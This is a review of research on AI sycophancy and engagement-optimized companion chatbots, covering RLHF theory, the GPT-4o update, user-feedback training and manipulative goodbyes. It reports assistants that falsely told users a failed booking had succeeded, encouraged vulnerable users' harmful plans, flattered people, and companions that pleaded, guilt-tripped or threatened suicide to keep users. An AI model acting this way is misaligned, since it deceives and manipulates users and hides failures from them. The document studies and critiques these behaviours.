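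Optimization had mixed effects. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's misattribution of a poem. As Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning, however, it repeated more misattributions and tailored its feedback more to what the user liked.

### When training amplifies agreement

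Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when each result should occur. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the procedure in the Great Wall example. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree with the user, r an answer's score and c the penalty weight. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/c) over the agreeing answers and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

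p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/(p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀)

Agreement increases whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. With a heavy penalty, this depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average. With a light one, a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction scores 0, 99% of agreeing answers score −0.2, and the other 1% score 2. Training makes agreement slightly rarer if the penalty weight is 1, but if the weight is 0.1, nearly every answer after training is one of the agreeing answers that score 2. The theory comes closest to describing a search for superstimuli when the penalty is light, because the result then depends on the most appealing flattery available rather than on typical flattery.

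The raters' choices create the difference in scores between agreeing answers and corrections, but the overall win rate isn't enough to predict it. In the theory, the difference depends on the log-odds that the agreeing answer beats a correction, averaged over comparisons. If the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time against each of nine corrections but only 1% of the time against a tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the average log-odds is about −0.09, so the corrections get the higher average score, because the raters' strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs their mild preference for agreement over the other nine.

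Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken suggestion or a challenge to the first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. Sharma and colleagues' mixed results could have come from a mix of both kinds of prompt.

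The proposed correction subtracts c log(m₁/m₀) from the score of any answer that agrees with a false claim, whenever that number is positive. In the Great Wall example, subtracting 0.20 brings agreement back from 65% to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the trained assistant least, but they did not train an assistant with it. To use it, a developer would need to know which users are mistaken and have a reliable detector of agreement. An assistant trained against that detector might learn to agree in ways the detector misses, for example by framing the facts selectively.

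### Agreement learned by imitation

Even a perfect correction would leave the 20% that was there before any rater took part. Language models first learn to predict text, and people often agree with each other in writing, so a model may well continue a conversation agreeably. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to rise with model size. If imitation explained all of the sycophancy, assistants would be about as agreeable as the people they imitate, and there would be no exaggerated signal to explain.

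*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at successive stages of training. It found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every version with further training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the further-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

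Imitation of ordinary text is therefore a poor explanation for this behaviour, but it doesn't follow that raters are the cause. Further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers written by people or other models, and Yao and colleagues' versions include that stage. A model could learn to give way by imitating examples of polite assistants, before anyone compares two answers.

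Sycophancy may also be several behaviours that look alike. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) examined three proposed kinds across 948 situations in which a user applies social pressure. A classifier given only the text could identify the kind 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the fourteenth layer onward. A single sycophancy score could therefore hide an increase in one kind if another decreased.

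Assistants also agree with users more often than people do, which imitation alone wouldn't predict. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In 2,000 cases where the forum's verdict went against the writer, the models on average sided with the writer 51% of the time. On general advice questions, they endorsed the user's actions 48% more than humans did. The models are from the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the rates may not hold for assistants released in 2026. The human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and the average friend is probably more lenient than they are.

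Imitation and ratings can easily both contribute, because p(1 − p) in the formula is small when the original model almost never agrees with a false claim, so training has little to amplify. In the Great Wall example, the training that raised agreement from 20% to 65% would leave it below 1% in a model that started at 0.1%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the same person asks the question and rates the answer, as when a ChatGPT user presses the thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters.

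In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training with a weighted mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

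Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the model generally looked good. They covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up ratings, the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the training.

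The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and was complete the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable, unsettling and distressing.

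The posts are a company's early account of its own mistake, and they don't include measurements of how much each change contributed. OpenAI didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would be the obvious test. The episode is still good evidence that an assistant can become noticeably more sycophantic while the people trying it out rate it well.

### Training on simulated users

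*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on what users' ratings could teach an assistant. The researchers trained a small version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. After each round they made the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations.

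The assistant had been through safety training and was almost harmless at first, but within a few rounds it behaved badly in all four settings. It encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, agreed with extreme political opinions, and played down the risks of harmful things that users were considering. In the fourth setting, a tool for booking tickets failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The assistant learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training.

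Every user in these experiments rewarded bad behaviour, so Williams and colleagues also tested a mix of users in the setting that resembled therapy. Most of the simulated users now rewarded sound advice, and only a few, whom the background text typically described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. Even when these few made up just 2% of users, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful plans while treating the rest properly. This earned it good ratings from both groups, whereas treating everyone the same way would have lost it the good ratings of one group or the other.

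Existing benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to reveal the change. Scores often barely moved, and they didn't move at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores but didn't change the behaviour much. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting it replaced lies about the booking with attempts to discourage users from making one.

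The researchers decided which users were vulnerable and what those users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would give a thumbs-up to encouragement to take drugs. It does show that a model can learn to give such encouragement when only a small minority of users reward it, provided that the model can identify those users from the conversation.

Unlike a plaster egg, which works on any bird of the right species, this assistant learned a different answer for each kind of user. Williams and colleagues point out that an assistant trained on paid raters usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. If they are right, the prediction that separately built systems will exaggerate the same cues should hold better for assistants trained on paid raters than for those trained on their own users'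 ratings.

### What agreeable advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues' 2026 paper also reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where the consensus on Reddit was that they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or criticize their actions. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

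| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Wish to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

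The effects on judgement were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they already had opinions about them. In an exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement.

People trusted the same reply less when it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced their judgement just as much. Whether the reply was warm or machine-like also made no difference to their judgement. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". These findings count against the prediction that people will develop resistance, because resistance depends on their noticing the harm.

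A bigger problem for the superstimulus account is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval. They left out a neutral condition because they found that people often read a neutral reply as approval. People may have rated the sycophantic chatbot higher only because they dislike disapproval, which wouldn't show that they prefer exaggerated approval to ordinary approval.

### Whether flattery counts as a superstimulus

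In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots. One affirmed their views, one challenged them, and a neutral one offered several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that affirmed their views, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to praise its objectivity.

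So reward models score agreement highly, and people like it too. The superstimulus account requires that people choose the more agreeable chatbot even when an ordinary alternative is available, and most did. The majority was modest, though, and 45.4% preferred one of the less agreeable chatbots.

There is also some evidence for thin copies. In another of these experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support, for making them feel valued and for giving them certainty about what to do, but not detectably higher for information.

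In a longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none for three weeks, with conversations every other day. People who had the sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who had the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people.

But the natural counterpart of a chatbot's sympathy is sympathy from another person, and the sycophantic chatbot fell slightly short of that. On average, its users felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but the gap was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for users of the neutral chatbot. They were also slightly more inclined to take a personal problem to friends and family. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise rated the same advice more highly when they thought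 a person had written it. On this evidence, a sycophantic assistant is a close substitute for a sympathetic friend. Because it is also available at any hour, it could change people's habits a great deal without being a superstimulus.

However, the chatbots in both studies were imitations of what training might produce. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed theirs to agree, but nobody had optimized it over millions of conversations to make people feel understood, and it had no memory of earlier conversations. A system trained to make people feel understood might well do this better than the friend.

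It is also unclear what such a system would exaggerate. An artificial egg can be larger than any real egg, but an answer can't agree with a factual claim more completely than a friend can. The system can give more lavish praise than a friend would. It can also agree more often, since few people have a friend who takes their side in every quarrel. If it exaggerates only how often it agrees, no single answer will look unusual, so a rater who compares two answers at a time won't notice.

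None of these studies varied the amount of flattery, so they don show whether some level puts people off. GPT-4o's release hints that one does. The model did well in small trials, but within days of the full release OpenAI was describing its flattery as uncomfortable and unsettling. Users may have liked individual answers but tired of the pattern, or the people who complained may have differed from those in the trials. We can't tell which from OpenAI's posts. Researchers have rarely asked users directly. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the field measures sycophancy and found that it had neglected human perception, even though the concept depends on how people see the behaviour.

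A better test would give people assistants that side with them in 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of disputes, and let them switch freely between assistants over several weeks. If more agreement is always more appealing, most people should end up with the assistant that always agrees. If they settle on the 80% assistant, they may value its agreement partly because it sometimes disagrees.

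## Companion chatbots and the effects of repeated exposure

Raters and users who click thumbs-up mostly judge one answer at a time. A companion app makes its money from people who keep coming back, so its developers have a reason to train on return visits. If they do, users encounter the behavior this training produces repeatedly for months.

### Training on conversations that continue

Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters, has published a detailed account of training a chatbot for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues started with GPT-J, a fairly small language model. They trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained reward models on records of conversations from the app, without paid raters.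 A reply counted as engaging if the user kept talking after it or didn't press the button for a different reply. On the live app, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message and showed the user the one the reward model scored highest.

In a thirty-day test, the company gave three separate groups of new users chatbots that each used a different version of the reward model. The table compares these groups with a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

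| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users would normally have stayed for a month, the most successful version would have kept about 13%.

All three versions kept more people than the plain chatbot, so a search that learns only from behaviour can find replies that bring people back. But the version optimized only for longer conversations produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports a similar split among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long conversations with Zo tended to have fewer of them. A company that trains on engagement therefore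 has to choose between longer conversations and more return visits. Asking for a different reply is a mild complaint, so the two versions that kept the most people had learned partly from disapproval.

Chai's search was weak. Picking the best of four replies with a reward model that scored only warmth would raise average warmth by about one standard deviation, compared with five in the made-up example of an assistant trained with a light penalty. Irvine and colleagues also didn't report what the winning replies had in common, so the chatbot may have become kinder, more dramatic or more sexual. They assumed that people who keep talking are captivated. Their paper is a company preprint with an X in place of some numbers.

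*Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a later paper on chat AIs, acknowledges that retention may not match what is truly of interest. It then proposes another proxy, the average time each visitor spends.

Chat logs give some idea of what a stronger search might find. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the logs of people who often talked to chatbots at great length, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, as after other messages. They continued for over 50% longer after a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The romantic messages may not have caused the longer conversations, because people who are already absorbed may be more likely to bring up love. But a reward model trained to predict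 whether a conversation will continue cannot distinguish these cases, and it could learn to favour romantic replies either way.

### Features that designers write in

Much of what keeps people in companion apps is deliberately designed and requires no model training. *Playing Games with My Heart* describes daily tasks and slot-machine games in an app called Linky, and a pop-up in another app, HiWaifu, that suggests similar characters whenever someone closes a chat. Replika's companion keeps a diary, which adds to the impression that it goes on living while the app is closed.

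The origin of the chatbots' own messages is less clear. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with companion chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The chatbots claimed to need care, coaxed people into talking longer and pushed the relationship forward. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up.

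Chen and Hiniker treat these messages as design that serves a company's profits. But a company could have produced them by instructing the chatbot to be clingy, by training it on engagement, or by training it, as Chai did, on novels, where abandoned lovers talk like this. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare the same model, with the same instructions, before and after training on engagement.

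### Companions as "hyper attachment objects"

De Freitas's claim that companion chatbots are "hyper attachment objects" is close to a superstimulus theory. He starts from attachment theory, which holds that people innately seek out a protective figure when they are distressed. Psychologists developed the theory to explain the bond between infants and their carers, and later extended it to adults. If the theory is right, companion chatbots could trigger this innate response through a few identifiable cues, as a plaster egg does in a nesting bird.

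De Freitas lists seven features of companion chatbots that should strengthen attachment: they respond to the user, seem to empathize, are always available, seem to have an inner life, validate the user's feelings, don't judge, and make the user want to look after them. In his comparison, only companions have all seven. Other people aren't always available and may judge, while pets don't empathize or validate. This is his own classification rather than a measurement, and it lists things companions are good at. A list that included touch, shared meals or help in an emergency would favour people.

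His evidence covers four established signs of attachment, one of which is wanting to stay close. In a survey, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, people talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked.

Another sign is distress at separation. When Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts became sadder and expressed more loss. The change was stronger than when OpenAI moved ChatGPT users from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

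Knowing that a companion chatbot is artificial doesn't seem to prevent users from feeling guilt, obligation or grief. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had marked as probably written by teenagers. Users described all three feelings even though they knew they were talking to software. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample can't show how common these feelings are.

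People also turn to attachment figures for comfort, and the best evidence that companion chatbots provide it comes from the experiments on loneliness. The last sign of attachment is that a secure relationship makes people more confident elsewhere. In a six-week trial, students who used a wellness companion came to feel more connected to their university. De Freitas considers the evidence for this sign the most tentative.

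"Hyper" seems a fair description if companion chatbots are compared with other technologies. But a superstimulus has to draw a stronger response than the natural signal, which here is a person or perhaps a pet. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their companion, and the survey didn't ask about mourning a person. They did report feeling closer to the companion than to friends, but people who keep using Replika may have had fewer close friends to begin with.

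### Goodbyes and the urge to care

De Freitas separately claims that a companion that pleads with its user not to leave could trigger the user's caregiving system as well as attachment. Attachment makes people seek comfort when they are distressed, and the related caregiving system makes them give comfort when someone else is. If both were triggered, leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need help.

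His main evidence is an earlier study of how companion chatbots respond when people say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of some sets of the longest conversations.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. The team collected 200 of these replies from each app. The share judged manipulative was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. The paper's headline average of 37.4% excludes Flourish,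 and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training or from developers' instructions. Chai's low rate is a small reason to doubt that training on engagement is the main cause, since Chai had reported such training two years earlier. But the other companies may have trained on engagement without saying so.

To measure the effect of these replies, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot responded with one of six replies, after which people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral goodbye in that experiment was slightly less warm.

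| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Protests that it's too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Says that it needs the user | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

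The paper reports that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×". This is a ratio of message counts, and it is large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. The most effective reply kept people about 82 seconds longer.

People also rated how they had felt just after the reply, and the researchers estimated how much of the effect each feeling accounted for. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear the "one more thing". Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, presumably because they were telling the chatbot off. Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for any of the effect. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of the users had said again that they were leaving, many of them politely.

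The results don't support the caregiving claim very well. The reply that appealed most directly to caregiving, "I exist solely for you, remember?", had the smallest effect on both time spent and messages sent, and guilt didn't explain that effect. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter after a single short conversation, because it usually depends on an established bond.

A fair test would therefore use people who are already attached, and De Freitas makes two untested predictions about them. Anything that increases attachment, such as personalization or repeated conversations, should make the pleading replies more effective. Feeling responsible for a companion should also help explain why some users see less of other people, even after allowing for the comfort they get from it.

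The most effective reply withholds something, like a cliffhanger, rather than exaggerating warmth or need, so it isn't an obvious superstimulus either. It also avoided the resistance that the clingier replies met. People in the later experiment recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it didn't make them want to quit. A cuckoo chick would have the same advantage if it kept its begging just below the level at which hosts reject it.

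### Liking and wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, as when someone enjoys a meal and returns to the restaurant, but a gambler may keep playing long after the game has stopped being fun. On a much smaller scale, the people who waited for the chatbot's "one more thing" stayed without expecting to enjoy the conversation more.

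Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether liking and wanting separate over four weeks of talking to a chatbot. This bears directly on the prediction that a superstimulus loses its appeal while people go on seeking it. They also varied the amount of the cue, which none of the experiments on flattery did.

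They used the language model Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion parameters. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers found another list, v, that makes the model's replies more "relationship-seeking" when added to h at one particular layer. They call v a steering vector and control its strength with a number λ:

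h′ = h + λv

At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values make it joke, express emotions, claim to have had experiences, talk about itself and show an interest in the user. Negative values make it formal and distant. The researchers derived v from about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one not. They used steering instead of telling the model how warm to be because users can get a model to drop such instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style, the steered model barely changed, while models given only instructions changed a great deal.

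The trial used five levels of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Of the 2,028 British adults who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. The researchers assigned each person one level at random and asked them to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

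### What four weeks of warmth did

The table compares the two warm levels with the two cold ones, averaged over the trial except where noted. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | The gap stayed about the same |
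| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell at all levels, faster with warmth |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose at all levels, faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

The appeal of warmth faded, partly because people tired of the warm chatbots and partly because they came to like the cold ones more. Their ratings of the warm chatbots as engaging fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19. Over twenty sessions, that amounts to a fall of about 3 points and a rise of nearly 4. A developer who judged warmth by first impressions would overestimate its lasting appeal, which is a problem for training on ratings of short conversations.

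Kirk and colleagues' main measure of wanting was sadness at the end of each week. Sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and about 0.6 points a week faster at λ = 0.5 than at λ = −0.5, so most of the rise happened whether or not the chatbot was warm. The rise also came mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People often feel sad when a daily activity ends, and they might have reported the same sadness after four weeks of another one, such as crosswords.

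At the end, the researchers also let people either say goodbye to the chatbot, which took a little time, or just leave, and 44% said goodbye. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had used the chatbot only once. But people didn't say goodbye significantly more often to warm chatbots than to cold ones, partly because the coldest version also got many goodbyes.

Kirk and colleagues then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23% of people, wanting rose while liking fell, which they treat as a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. For every 11 who discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot instead of politics with a cold one, about one more did. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell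 slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts the same as someone with a serious problem.

Chatbot warmth had no discernible effect on people's psychological or social health. For emotional health, which combines measures of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, the estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Warm chatbots put people in a slightly better mood straight after each chat, but this benefit shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

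The trial gives modest support to the time-course prediction. The chatbot's appeal faded a little, while sadness at parting and the intention to seek companionship grew. But the researchers set the sessions and paid participants to attend, instead of letting them seek out the chatbot freely, so attendance does not measure how much they wanted to use it. What participants say about their future use may also not match what they do.

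Heavy users may also respond differently. Only 4% of the people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial used AI for companionship daily beforehand, and ten minutes a day is little compared with the hours some Replika users spend. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at first were more socially engaged with them later. But participants chose how much to use the chatbots, so the survey can't show that heavier use caused the later engagement.

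The warm chatbots were also more sycophantic. The steered model's average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably got more agreement too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement. No one had trained the chatbots to win people over, so a companion optimized on millions of conversations might have a stronger hold on its users.

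### Why moderate warmth was the most appealing

People found the moderately warm chatbot (λ = 0.5) the most engaging, became the most attached to it and saw it most as a friend. At λ = 1, they liked the chatbot less and grew less attached. This result would refute the superstimulus account if the account said that more of a cue always draws a stronger response.

But the account predicts a peak near familiar values for a rearrangement dimension, where more of one quality means less of another. Warmth of this sort seems to be such a dimension. To check their steering vector, the researchers had people rate the chatbot on scales such as cold to warm and tool to friend, where moving towards one end means moving away from the other. In a ten-minute chat, a sentence about the chatbot's feelings also takes the place of one about the user's. The peak was also close to what people were used to. Kirk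 and colleagues scored 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking, and the median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28.

This explanation would be much more convincing if someone had said before the result which kind of dimension warmth is. Kirk and colleagues did predict that preferences wouldn't follow a straight line, but a peak at almost any level would have confirmed that.

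It also isn't clear that other chatbots are the right standard for what is familiar. If the natural signal is a close friend's warmth, even λ = 1 might be no warmer than that, and the trial would not have tested an exaggerated signal. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the warmest version put people off because they don't expect a machine to show so much emotion or claim to have life experiences. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same messages but telling some people that a person wrote them. If those people preferred the warmest messages, the peak would reflect people's expectations of machines rather than their response to warmth.

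The trial's results on memory are harder to explain with the superstimulus account. A chatbot can remember more without getting worse in other ways, so memory looks like an intensity dimension, and people should prefer a chatbot that has more of it. But memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, even though they noticed it. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for the rest. The trial compared only some memory with none, so a companion with years of shared history might still be more appealing.

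The peak suggests that a developer who optimized accurately for engagement would end up with a moderately warm companion. An inaccurate reward model could still push warmth past the peak, as in the made-up example about an assistant.

### Relief from loneliness

Companion chatbots also do some people good. In experiments by De Freitas and other researchers, people felt less lonely right after talking to one. It helped more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard. When people used a companion every day for a week, they got some relief each time, but the relief didn't build up.

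Longer studies have found more mixed results. In the six-week trial, students who used the wellness companion became less lonely and had better wellbeing than those who didn't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. It found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* reports that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing through less contact with other people, but this may be because lonely people are more likely to seek companions and keep using them.

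Researchers at OpenAI and MIT ran a four-week randomized trial of chatbot use that both sides of this debate discuss. Kirk and colleagues cite it as one reason for concern about emotional dependence and reduced socializing, especially in heavy users. Guingrich and Graziano count it as evidence that people can become attached or addicted to chatbots beyond normal technology use. But the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one left people better or worse off overall.

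Some users may benefit much more than an average can show. In a study that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, and nobody can know what would have happened without the app. But if even a small fraction of those users are right, the benefit is large.

Comparisons with people most directly test whether a companion chatbot is a superstimulus, and so far chatbots haven't clearly outperformed people. In De Freitas's experiments, a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a stranger did. In another study he describes, texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly assigned human peer. Participants in the human group had first met their partners briefly in person, which may have helped, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

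These experiments also supplied the human partner. Outside the laboratory, a lonely person at three in the morning may have nobody to text. De Freitas lists constant availability among the features that companions have and people lack. If companions exaggerate anything about friendship, it may be this availability. Kirk and colleagues' trial couldn't test this, because participants could talk to the chatbot only once each weekday.

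## How users, developers and laws limit the process

People are much harder to exploit than gulls. They notice when a product wastes their time, complain about it, switch to another and warn their children about it. Companies should therefore lose customers who come to regret using their products, and the products that survive should be ones people are still glad to have a year later. If this is right, superstimuli made by AI will be a minor, temporary problem that doesn't require a law.

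Several results already described fit this optimistic view. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. People disliked comments written with generic AI tools, and interest in Sora's generated videos faded within months. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots lost much of their advantage over cold ones within four weeks.

But GPT-4o's flattery was crude enough for people to notice, whereas the participants who called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" didn't notice that it was flattering them. If developers retrain in response to complaints, they will tend to remove the flattery that users can detect and keep the rest. The cuckoo model predicts something similar for parasites' signals.

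Companies may also have little reason to respond to the users who adapt. Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 90 spend 20 minutes a day on it and 10 spend four hours. The ten heavy users account for 2,400 of the 4,200 daily minutes. If a change to the app leads the 90 to cut their use by a tenth and the other ten to increase theirs by a tenth, total use rises by 60 minutes a day. A company that judges the change by time spent will keep it, even though nine in ten users now use the app less.

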